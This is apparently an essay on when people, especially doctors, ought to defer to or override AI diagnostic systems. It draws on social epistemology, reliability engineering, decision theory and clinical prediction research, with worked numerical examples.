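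Critics disagree about how much of preemption to reject. Jäger and Dormandy, who are moderates, think someone who has no idea of the answer may be right to let a highly reliable authority's view replace their own. Jäger lists Lackey among those who think this is never right. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey argues that neither adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor replacing one's own with them is right as a general policy.

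Jäger also values understanding, which preemption does little to promote. Good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, not to drop them and copy the answer. Likewise, a doctor who copies a machine's diagnoses may learn little from them. This is a good reason to go over the machine's verdict with the doctor, but it doesn't show that the doctor's own diagnosis would be more accurate.

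### Missed reasons, absurd verdicts and corrupt communities

Defenders of preemption accept that experts are fallible. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, grants that they can be arrogant, have blind spots and make mistakes. It is harder to say what a person who defers to experts can do about these failings.

An authority may have missed a reason that one has. Jäger tells a story about the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but it is unclear from the story whether the instructor knew the trainee's reasons for the original plan.

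Constantin and Grundmann can reply that their view doesn't cover evidence the authority ignored. They also discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain evening. A layperson who looks up at a clear sky that evening and sees no comet may reject the prediction. Constantin and Grundmann say the question is then no longer within the astronomer's field of authority, because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's. Jäger points out that the astronomer would also lose authority if the layperson did see the comet, which is odd. The exception for ignored evidence handles the case more simply, since the astronomer made the prediction before anyone could look.

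An authority's verdict may also be absurd. Suppose a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. If the patient's own reasons no longer count, the patient seems to have no basis for refusing. Zagzebski answers that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient can be surer that 4,000 pills are too many than that the doctor is reliable. But a patient who reasons this way has weighed their own view against the doctor's, much as the total evidence view recommends.

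Grundmann's answer in *Preemptive Authority* is stricter. He thinks outrageousness alone doesn't discredit a verdict, because some outrageous verdicts are true. According to Jäger, Grundmann would instead let a layperson use evidence that doesn't depend on expertise in the field, such as evidence that other authorities disagree, that the expert made a mistake in logic, or that the verdict implies something false in another discipline. These checks would probably catch the 4,000 pills, since any pharmacist would object.

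Lackey suggests following an authority except when one knows, or is sure, that it is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople can rarely know this, and that they are often sure of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. The experiment on how often people are wrong when they feel nearly certain supports this reply. But the experiment is evidence only against relying on the feeling of certainty, and there may be better ways to recognize an error.

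Lackey also worries about people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists. They choose their authorities by the standards they have learned. If those authorities' views then replace their own reasons, they can't find out that they chose badly. Jäger thinks this is a problem only for theories on which someone counts as an authority just because others believe they are one. If an authority must actually be better placed to know, the leaders of such a community aren't authorities. He admits that this doesn't help followers who can't tell the difference. Weighing all their evidence might not help them much either, since most of it comes from the same community, but it would at least let them use whatever comes from outside.

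### Where the two views lead to different decisions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites a formal model by Bokros in support of the total evidence view. The model judges beliefs only by their accuracy and assumes that the person has no evidence that the authority lacks. The person's new confidence is a weighted average:

new confidence = w × authority's confidence + (1 − w) × own confidence

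Here w is the probability the person assigns to the authority being the better judge. If the person is certain of this, w is 1 and their own opinion gets no weight, which amounts to preemption. People are almost never entitled to be certain, so Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is correct in the great majority of cases.

In practice the difference can be tiny. Suppose the doctor estimates a 70 percent chance of a clot and the system estimates 20 percent. If the doctor is 95 percent sure that the system is the better judge, the weighted average is 22.5 percent. If the doctor is only 70 percent sure, it is 35 percent. The average rises above 50 percent only if the doctor is less than 40 percent sure, and a doctor with so little confidence in the system would hardly be treating it as an authority.

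The example of 1,000 cases gives the same result for yes-or-no verdicts. Someone who weighs the two opinions correctly, and has no other information, will side with the machine in every disagreement, because it has a 69 percent chance of being right. They will get 900 cases right, the same number as by preempting, and only their confidence will differ. A person who preempts is 90 percent confident in every answer, while a person who weighs correctly is 69 percent confident when the two opinions disagree and 97 percent confident when they agree. The second person can therefore better judge which patients need another test. This illustrates a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes an ideal reasoner expect to do worse.

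If everyone weighed evidence correctly, there would be little reason for preemption. Raz's investor does worse than the expert only by giving their own opinion more weight than its record deserves. Such mistakes may be common, if Ahlstrom-Vij is right that people who feel free to depart from a good rule tend to do so too often. The total evidence view is probably the better account of what an ideal reasoner would believe, but preemption may still be the better policy for a hospital to teach.

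The two views do conflict when a person thinks that the machine had all the facts but weighed them badly. The total evidence view allows the person to override the machine, while Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption does not. Of the 260 disagreements described earlier, their rule would require following the machine in the 220 where the person had merely weighed the same facts differently. It would allow overriding the machine in the 40 where the person had noticed something special, provided the machine's data lacked it, and so would permit the policy that scored 920.

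### Whether a machine can be an authority

Zagzebski thinks that even a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for her. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* also allows an object, or even a strategy, to be an authority. But she thinks people have a stronger kind of authority, because it involves trust between the two parties. Nick Bostrom goes further and would have people defer to a future superintelligence whenever feasible.

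Some philosophers think that an authority must have beliefs or be able to communicate its reasons. Rico Hauswald's account, as Lange describes it, requires only that the source be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and some AI systems may meet this condition. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), arguing that expertise requires understanding and that AI systems can't be genuine experts. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, they conclude that AI can have only weak authority, in certain contexts.

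Boisseau (2026) argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Hauswald and others revise the concepts of social epistemology to fit AI. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests avoiding the dispute by reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, without claiming that it is one. Bell reads Amber Ross's 2024 work on when to defer to opaque AI as taking this approach. Lange cites Ross when pointing out that human authorities can be opaque too. Few patients can follow all of a cardiologist's reasoning, so opacity alone doesn't rule out deferring to a machine.

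How much the dispute matters depends on which argument for preemption one accepts. Raz's argument requires only a better record, so it would apply even to a machine that understood nothing. Keren's account requires the authority to have good reasons for its belief, and Constantin and Grundmann's argument requires it to have evaluated the person's evidence better than the person did. Someone could deny that a machine has reasons or evaluates anything. But a doctor choosing a treatment can still use Raz's argument, which was originally about action.

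### Lange's four conditions

Lange thinks that some AI systems could be authorities, but that their opacity strengthens the usual objections to preemption. Users impressed by a system's record may wrongly assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. They may also find it harder to notice when a system is unreliable, because it doesn't show the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal a bad human expert. If AI systems also select what people read, they can reinforce a false picture without anyone noticing. And a doctor who sets aside their own reasons in favor of an unexplained verdict has no new reasons to replace them.

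These objections apply better to an image classifier that produces a single score than to a language model. A language model can express doubt and write out reasons, although those reasons may not be what led to its answer. The objection about missed reasons also concerns a mistake that users make. Telling users what data the system used might correct that mistake without asking them to weigh every verdict against their own.

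Lange proposes that people should defer to an AI authority by default, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, as when developers tested it only on adults and the patient is a child.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
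- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A less reliable doctor's disagreement alone is therefore not enough to justify overriding the machine. Although Lange calls this a total evidence view, it would lead to much the same decisions as Constantin and Grundmann's preemption, which also applies only within the authority's field and makes an exception for evidence the authority ignored. The main difference is that Lange wants doctors to keep using their own reasons while looking for these exceptions, partly so that they don't lose their skills.

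Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect when one of the four conditions applies. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come closest. But Lange sets no matching standard for the person. A hospital's system might fail Lange's standard for lack of continuing checks and still be right more often than the doctors, whose accuracy may not be checked either. The doctors would then have reason to be cautious about the system, but if they relied on their own judgment instead, they would be relying on the worse source.

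The fourth condition is easy to abuse, because people can tell themselves that almost any hunch reflects something the system didn't take into account. Lange suggests that a person with such a reason could enter it into the system and ask for an updated assessment. If the verdict doesn't change, the doctor can still object that the system gave the fact too little weight, but no longer that it lacked the fact.

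## What decision theory and reliability engineering say about combining two fallible sources

A doctor using a diagnostic system has two fallible sources for one answer. Since the 1950s, engineers have studied how to get reliable results from unreliable parts, and decision theorists have worked out how much weight to give each of several fallible advisers. Their findings mostly favor following the better of two sources, but they also show when a weaker source can improve on a stronger one.

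### Redundant parts and final checkers

Early computers contained thousands of parts, any of which could misfire. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine out of such parts. His simplest method, which appeared in print in 1956, was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and accept the answer that at least two of them gave. If each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time and the copies fail independently, the chance that the majority is wrong is

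3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028

Three machines that are right 90 percent of the time therefore make one that is right about 97 percent of the time.

But the vote counter can fail too. If it reverses the result 8 percent of the time, the whole system is wrong slightly more than 10 percent of the time, so a single copy would have been better. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can't keep errors under control unless each vote counter fails less than one time in six. He also pointed out that a system can't be more reliable than the part that produces its final output. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

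Von Neumann got around this limit by having no single final part. Each signal travels along a bundle of lines and counts as a "yes" if nearly all of the lines carry it. In an example that Shannon reports, parts that fail once in 200 operations make a system that fails once in 10²⁰, but the system needs 60,000 times as many parts. In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) similarly proved that enough relays (electrically operated switches) in the right arrangement make a circuit as reliable as one likes, however unreliable each relay is.

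A person who can override a machine is a final part in von Neumann's sense. Von Neumann's limit applies to how well the person chooses between the two answers, which may differ from how well they diagnose alone. In the example of 1,000 cases, a doctor who chooses correctly in more than 180 of the 260 disagreements will beat the system, even though the doctor alone is right only 80 percent of the time.

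Adding a second opinion is also different from adding a spare part. Lecture notes from James Madison University give the standard formulas for two independent parts. If the system works as long as either part does, as with two pumps that can each supply a building, its reliability is

1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.8) = 0.98

If both parts have to work, like two routers on a single path, it is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

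These are also the best and worst results of selective override, 980 and 720 right answers. The pumps reach 98 percent without anyone knowing which one has broken, because one working pump keeps the water flowing. To do as well with two conflicting diagnoses, someone has to know which is wrong.

A checker who must approve every answer is like the second router, because a right answer gets through only if the machine finds it and the checker accepts it. The veto makes sense when a wrong action is much worse than no action, but each right answer the checker blocks is a loss. Lyons (1962) presents redundancy as a supplement to two older principles of reliable design, which are to use the most reliable components and to keep the system as simple as possible. An extra checker complicates the system, so the checker has to catch enough errors to be worth adding.

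### How much weight each source deserves

Decision theorists have found the best way to combine independent yes-or-no opinions. Each opinion gets a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its source's odds of being right:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The rule gives each source a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its reliability, and chooses the answer with the greater total weight. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that no other rule is right more often if the sources err independently and both answers were equally likely at the start. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, prove a more general version. Both papers also assume that a source is equally reliable whichever answer is correct.

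The rule uses logarithms because independent evidence multiplies odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A machine that is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. A person who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of 1.39. If the machine's answer is yes and the person's is no, the odds in favor of yes are 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1. The person's answer lowers the odds from 9 to 1, but it can never outweigh the machine's because its weight is smaller.

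Two people who agree can override the machine. Their combined weight of 2.77 is greater than the machine's, and the odds are 16 to 9 that they are right and it is wrong. A majority vote among the three is right 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the machine alone. Nitzan and Paroush show that the best source should decide alone only if its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others.

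Shapley and Grofman give an example with five people, two of whom are right 90 percent of the time and three 60 percent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the best members alone. With the proper weights, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the two best members decide when they agree and the other three only break ties between them. With just one machine and one person, there is never a tie for the person to break.

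Agreement deserves less weight when people share mistakes. If the two people err independently, both are wrong in 4 percent of cases. Suppose instead that they went to the same medical school and are both wrong in 8 percent of cases, although each is still right 80 percent of the time. When they agree, the odds that they are right fall from 16:1 to 8.5:1. That is slightly below the machine's 9:1, so the machine's answer is again the better choice. For numerical estimates, a formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated* implies that two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.3 independent judges.

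### When one answer is much more common

The weights above assume that both answers were equally likely at the start. Nitzan and Paroush's general theorem adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the sum, along with a term for cases where one error is worse than the other. The prior odds can justify choosing the less reliable source's answer.

Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 patients have a clot, and that the system is still right about 90 percent of both the sick and the healthy patients, and the doctor about 80 percent of both. Their 260 disagreements then divide as follows:

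| System's verdict | Only the doctor is right | Only the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot | 68 | 27 |
| No clot | 12 | 153 |
| **Total** | 80 | 180 |

Overriding the system in every disagreement would still lower the total from 900 to 800. But a doctor who overrides only when the system reports a clot gets 941 right. The total rises because clots are uncommon, so many of the system's alarms are false. Only 135 of its 220 positive verdicts, or 61 percent, are correct, while the doctor is right about 80 percent of those same patients, even with no private information and no talent for spotting the system's mistakes. The doctor is the better source in these cases, so under the principle one should follow the doctor.

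With these reliabilities, letting the doctor cancel alarms but not raise them is the most accurate rule when about 3 to 31 percent of patients have the condition. A hospital may still reject this rule because a missed clot is far more dangerous than an unnecessary scan. It could also retune the system to raise fewer false alarms, which would leave the doctor less to correct. The example still shows that a machine with a better overall record than the doctor can be less reliable than the doctor whenever it gives a particular answer.

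### What a dissenting opinion is worth

If the person's vote never outweighs the machine's, one might wonder whether to ask for it at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower a decision maker's expected utility, provided they use it correctly. Before hearing the information, they have some best option. After hearing it, they can still take that option, and will switch only if another now has a higher expected value. Averaged over everything they might hear, the result is therefore at least as good as before:

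average of (best expected value after the information) ≥ best expected value before it

The two sides are equal if nothing the decision maker might hear would change the choice. This is true for someone who has the machine's answer and is about to hear the person's, if the two possible answers were equally likely at the start. As before, the chance that the machine is right rises from 90 to 97 percent if the person agrees and falls to 69 percent if the person disagrees. The machine's answer is the better choice either way, so hearing the person's opinion does not increase the number of right answers.

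Even when a disagreement between the doctor and the system is a poor reason to override the system, it can be a good reason to check again if there is a third option, such as a further test. Suppose that the hospital can give 260 of its 1,000 patients a scan that always settles the question. Scanning patients chosen at random would correct about 26 of the system's 100 errors, while scanning the 260 patients about whom the doctor and the system disagree would correct 80.

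Good's proviso that people use the information correctly is hard to meet, because doctors may give their own opinions too much weight. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a hospital will gain accuracy by adding a human opinion to a machine's.

### The override threshold

The override threshold shows how selective a person has to be. Suppose the person overrides the machine in a share *a* of the 80 cases in which only the person is right, and in a share *b* of the 180 cases in which only the machine is right. Overriding adds 80*a* right answers and loses 180*b*, so it raises accuracy only if

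*a* ÷ *b* > 180 ÷ 80 = 2.25

A doctor who overrides the system in half the cases where only the doctor is right must do so in fewer than 22 percent of the cases where only the system is right. The doctor in the earlier example, who noticed something special about 40 patients and was right about 30 of them, easily passes this test. That doctor overrode the system in 37.5 percent of the 80 cases where only the doctor was right and 5.6 percent of the 180 where only the system was right, a ratio of 6.75.

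On a yes-or-no question, the threshold is equivalent to requiring that more than half of a person's overrides be correct, though it may seem stricter. The ratio must be 2.25 because there are 2.25 times as many chances to override wrongly as to override rightly.

If the errors are independent, the threshold is the machine's odds of being right divided by the person's. For a person who is right 80 percent of the time, it rises quickly as the machine improves:

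| Machine's reliability | Only the machine is right, per 1,000 | Only the person is right, per 1,000 | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 170 | 120 | 1.42 |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 198 | 8 | 24.75 |

A better machine also leaves less to gain from overriding. Someone who never made a bad override could add 80 right answers to the 90 percent machine's total but only 8 to the 99 percent machine's, and would have to find those 8 cases among 206 disagreements. A habit of overriding that helped with an old system can therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if the person's judgment is as good as before.

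The threshold also rises when person and machine make the same mistakes. In the earlier variation with only 150 disagreements, where the machine was right in 125 and the person in 25, the threshold would be 5. For the better of the two doctors in the Boston emergency-room test, the threshold at triage would be only about 1.7 if the doctor's errors and the model's were independent, and higher if both misread the same confusing charts.

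### Why no fixed rule is safe

Counts of past cases are enough to calculate the threshold, but applying it requires some sign of when the person is likely to be right in a disagreement. Confidence is one obvious sign. If the machine is 60 percent sure and the doctor is 90 percent sure, it seems reasonable to follow the doctor.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that combining two sources can reduce accuracy even when both judge their own reliability perfectly. They assume that each source's probabilities are calibrated, so that exactly 70 percent of the cases to which it gives a 70 percent chance turn out to be positive. Their theorem covers every fixed rule for turning the probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or following whichever source is more confident. Unless the rule essentially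 always defers to the same source, it will be less accurate in some situation than the worst source on its own.

A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows how this happens. In a group of 50 patients, the machine gives 40 a 75 percent chance of a clot, and 30 of those 40 have one. The doctor gives 15 patients a one-in-three chance, and 5 of those 15 have one. Each is certain and right about the rest of the patients, so both are perfectly calibrated. Ten patients are in both uncertain groups, and none of them has a clot.

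For those 10, the machine gives a 75 percent probability of a clot, and the doctor is 67 percent sure there isn't one. A rule that follows the more confident source uses the machine's answer and is wrong about all 10. The rule and the machine each get 40 of the 50 patients right, and the doctor gets 45. If we add another 50 patients for whom the doctor and the machine swap roles, each gets 85 of the 100 right, but the rule gets only 80. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 80 right.

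The machine's 75 percent is correct for its 40 patients as a group, but not for the 10 the doctor is doubtful about. Calibration describes each source separately, while a good rule for combining them depends on how often each is right given the other's answer. Shapley and Grofman gave a more extreme example, in which one of three advisers is sure to be wrong, no one knows which, and each of the others is right 90 percent of the time. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority but reject a unanimous verdict.

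Peng and colleagues' theorem has one exception. When a calibrated source gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is never wrong, so it is always safe to follow. They suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. But the exception doesn't cover a probability of 95 percent, or a feeling of certainty, which often misled people in the experiment on causes of death.

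The theorem implies that every such rule fails in some situations, but a rule may still work in most. It also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of right answers. If the goal is instead an accurate probability, scored by squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse source. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to do better on yes-or-no decisions. The first is to use sources that err independently, as the log-odds weights require, but this is hard to ensure for a person and a machine. The second is to collect cases in which both sources gave an answer and someone later found out the truth, and to learn from these when each source should prevail. In the example above, such records would quickly show that patients in both uncertain groups don't have clots.

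### The conditions for complementarity

A doctor can examine the patient, so the final decision doesn't have to follow a fixed rule for combining two probabilities. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, allow the final decision to depend on anything about the case. They record whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision are each right, which gives eight possible patterns. They ask which mixtures of these patterns produce complementarity, meaning final decisions that outperform both sources.

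Their main theorem assumes that when person and machine agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Complementarity then requires two things, and these are also enough to guarantee it:

- When the final decision follows the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
- When the final decision follows the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

If the machine is more accurate than the person, the condition on following the person is sufficient by itself. That condition is the general form of the override threshold. It compares good and bad overrides directly and doesn't require independent errors.

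The condition differs from a common standard called appropriate reliance, which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting the machine's correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting its wrong advice more often than accepting it. A doctor can meet this standard and still do worse than the machine alone. Suppose that only the machine is right in 180 cases, and the doctor follows it in 100 of them. Only the doctor is right in another 80, and the doctor keeps their own answer in 50 of those. This doctor meets both parts of the standard but gets 870 cases right, 30 fewer than the machine. A doctor can also fail the standard and beat the machine. The doctor who noticed something special about 40 patients made 30 good overrides and 10 bad ones. That doctor accepted the machine's wrong advice in 50 of the 80 cases, but still got 920 right.

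People sometimes also abandon an answer that they and the machine share. A doctor who sees the system agree might become suspicious, think again and change their mind. Campagner and colleagues' most general theorem covers this possibility. If the machine is the more accurate source, complementarity requires that

good overrides − bad overrides > right shared answers abandoned − wrong shared answers corrected

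A doctor who makes 30 good overrides and 10 bad ones gets 20 more answers right than the system. If the doctor also abandons 25 right answers that the system shared, and corrects only 2 shared wrong ones, the doctor ends up with 3 fewer right answers than the system.

Campagner and colleagues present their work as an answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which they describe as covering rules based on each source's overall accuracy. The theorem is broader and also covers rules that use a calibrated probability for each case. But they are right that it doesn't rule out complementarity for a decision maker who has further information. Their own theorems specify what the tally of good and bad overrides must be, but not how to achieve it, so they are more useful for auditing a hospital than for advising a doctor at the bedside. The final decisions beat both sources in three of the seven clinical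 studies that Campagner and colleagues examined.

### When a less accurate machine is the better adviser

A machine can also help people decide when to override it by reporting its confidence in each answer. How much this helps depends on the machine's metacognitive sensitivity, or how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence scores separate right from wrong no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that they do so perfectly. Metacognitive sensitivity is different from calibration. A machine that is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use its confidence to tell which answers to doubt.

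Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out what the best possible user could do with such a machine. In their simplest model, the person is right with a fixed probability *c*. The person follows the machine whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely than *c* to be right, and otherwise relies on their own answer. If the machine's reliability is *m*, the results at the two extremes are easy to calculate:

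useless confidence: the larger of *m* and *c*

perfect confidence: *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

If a person who is right 80 percent of the time works with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, but whose confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, the pair gets 90 percent of answers right. If the machine is right only 70 percent of the time but its confidence identifies every error, the person takes over in exactly those cases, and the pair gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 94 percent, right. By Li and Steyvers's formula for the cases in between, a machine that is right 75 percent of the time, and whose confidence has a sensitivity of 0.95, brings the pair to about 91 percent, which makes it a better adviser than the 90 percent machine even though it is less accurate than the person.

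The advantage disappears if the person can only guess, because the person is then no help when the machine's confidence is low. The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the machine's confidence is high or low. If the same cases are hard for both, the person will help less when the machine's confidence is low. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that it is also an idealization to assume the user knows exactly how likely the machine is to be right at each level of confidence.

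They tested the idea on 110 people, who watched colored dots move across a screen for three seconds and had to say which of four colors was the most common. Each person gave an answer, saw the answer and confidence of a simulated AI assistant, and could then change their own. Alone, they were right about 55 percent of the time. The results depended heavily on which of five assistants they had:

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
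|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People with the assistant that was 55 percent accurate did better than those with three of the four more accurate ones. People using the least sensitive assistant did little better than they would have by copying its answers. Those using the most sensitive assistants scored far higher than either they or the assistants did alone, so at least some people can override selectively when they have a good cue.

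Li and Steyvers set the assistants' accuracy and sensitivity separately, but in real systems the two tend to rise together. Across 102 variants of older open language models on a reading test, they found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and sensitivity, so a buyer won't often have to choose between them. The participants also had favorable conditions for learning how far to trust the assistant's confidence, because they saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials. Doctors often learn a patient's true diagnosis much later or not at all, so they have less chance to learn how often a system is right when it reports 70 percent confidence.

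## Overriding because of something the machine does not know

Even if a doctor can't tell from a system's confidence when to doubt it, she may have information about the patient that the system lacks. The standard example of such private information is about going to the cinema.

### The broken leg

Suppose a formula predicts, nearly always correctly, whether a person will go to the cinema in a given week. An observer then learns that the person is in a cast with a broken thigh bone. Dawes, Faust and Meehl used this example in a 1989 article, which Bishop and Trout quote, and concluded that the observer should discard the prediction. They added that nobody could write every such event into the formula, because the list of things that might keep someone at home is endless.

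Overriding the formula here is consistent with the principle, because a source that is more reliable overall can be less reliable in a particular kind of case. Suppose the formula got 900 of its 1,000 predictions right. Five of the 1,000 predicted a visit by someone who had just broken a leg, and all five were wrong. Anyone who has seen the cast will be right nearly every time in such weeks, and is therefore a better source than the formula in those cases.

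Such weeks are too rare to be noticeable in the formula's overall score. Without those 5 weeks, it would be 900 out of 995, which is still about 90 percent. Because they are rare, overriding the formula for every broken leg also adds only 5 right answers in 1,000.

### How strong the fact has to be

Most private information is weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose the formula is right 90 percent of the time when it predicts a visit, so the odds of a visit are 9 to 1. The observer then learns that the person has a cold. Among people with that prediction, colds are three times as common in those who stay home as in those who go, so the odds fall to 3 to 1. The cold is relevant and the formula didn't use it, but the person will still probably go, so it isn't a good enough reason to override.

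A fact would have to be more than nine times as common among those who stay home as among those who go out to make staying home the more likely outcome. If the formula's predictions were right 99 percent of the time, the fact would have to be more than 99 times as common.

An override based on private information should therefore meet three conditions:

- The machine's inputs don't include the fact.
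- There are documented grounds for thinking that the fact predicts the outcome strongly enough to reverse the verdict.
- Nothing the machine does use already reflects the fact.

The last condition is easy to overlook. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk to a patient with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The score uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and the level of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. But a patient who has already bled heavily because of the drug will probably have low hemoglobin, which raises the score. A doctor who adds the whole risk from blood thinners to the score would count part of it twice. The doctor needs to know how much worse patients on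 blood thinners do than other patients with the same score.

### Meehl's standard

In 1957, Meehl wrote that one should override a well-tested rule when the "situation is as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom". Bishop and Trout agree, and advise people to resist overriding well beyond the point where it seems reasonable to them. They mention a psychologist who built a rule for predicting which people convicted of child sexual abuse will reoffend. The psychologist admitted that one should always correct the rule if it gives a dead person some chance of reoffending.

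Bishop and Trout ask for documented reasons because people can easily make up a causal story. For years, people blamed autism on mothers who rejected their children. The evidence was that parents of autistic children could remember times when they had not been accepting. Parents of other children can presumably remember such times too, so the memories don't show that rejection causes autism. But people with a story like this feel they understand the cause, and they then think they know when a rule will fail.

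Bishop and Trout are more willing to allow overriding when people understand why a rule works, and they call such a rule grounded. For example, one rule for judging the extent of prostate cancer uses the patient's age, a blood test, a pathologist's grading of tissue samples and a scan. Doctors understand why each of these except age is informative. An expert with a well-tested theory of the disease can sometimes improve on such a rule, especially by using a fact that the rule leaves out.

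Other rules work although nobody has a tested theory of why. For example, one can predict whether a couple will say they are happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. In one study, this rule misclassified only two of 42 couples. A counselor who notices something unusual about a couple has no theory for judging whether it matters. Bishop and Trout conclude that people should be more reluctant to override a rule that nobody can explain, though they may feel freer to do so. Nobody can explain why the counselor's judgment works either, and the rule has the better record.

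### Adding the exception to the rule

When experts find a fact that regularly makes a rule fail, Bishop and Trout would add that fact to the rule, as long as the rule stays easy to use. They expect an expert's advantage over the best available rule to be temporary. Dawes and colleagues give an example from intensive care. In a 1989 study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiology and chronic illness. By 1991, a new version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did. This fits Bishop and Trout's expectation, although it doesn't show that APACHE-III did better because it used what the specialist had noticed.

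Experts may also be better at noticing facts than at combining them. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then for overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula combining the nine feature ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. An expert who knows something the machine does not may likewise do more good by reporting it than by acting on it.

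If nobody can add the fact to the rule, the person has to override it themselves. Bishop and Trout advise returning to the rule for the next case, because even a justified override can weaken the habit of following it.

### More broken legs than there are

In experiments that let people override a rule, they usually find more broken legs than there are. Because real ones are so rare, even a few false ones can do more harm than the real ones do good. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Ten of its 100 errors are due to a broken leg. A person spots 9 of these 10 but also thinks they see a broken leg in 33 of the other 990 cases. If the machine is right as often in those 33 as in the rest of the 990, it is right in 30 of them, and overriding it has this effect:

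900 + 9 + 3 − 30 = 882

The person found nearly every real exception and was misled by only one ordinary case in 30, but still did worse than the machine. To match the machine, they could be misled by no more than 11 ordinary cases, or one in 90.

Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with more private knowledge did worse. Participants had to say which of two baseball players had won the National League's Most Valuable Player award in years between 1940 and 1961. The experimenters correctly told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Picking that player every time would have produced 14 right answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse, even though they were more likely to remember some of the winners. The experts apparently followed this strategy less often.

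Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tested this in only a few settings. In some of the experiments, including one by Goldberg, people saw only the test profiles that the rule used, so they had no private information.

A special fact can also be real without making the case unusual. The psychology department at the University of Oregon screened out weak graduate applicants with a formula based on grades and test scores. To test the formula, Dawes secretly passed along any screened-out applicants who seemed to have a strength that it missed. The admissions committee didn't notice, and rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cutoff with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The committee's ratings don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. But anyone who had read only one applicant's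 file might have thought the strength justified an exception.

### What interviews add

When the formula uses only the file, an interview gives the interviewer information the formula lacks. Good's theorem implies that this extra information shouldn't make predictions worse if people use it correctly. But unstructured interviews, which follow no fixed list of questions, make people's predictions worse. Bishop and Trout call this the interview effect and consider it one of the most robust findings in psychology.

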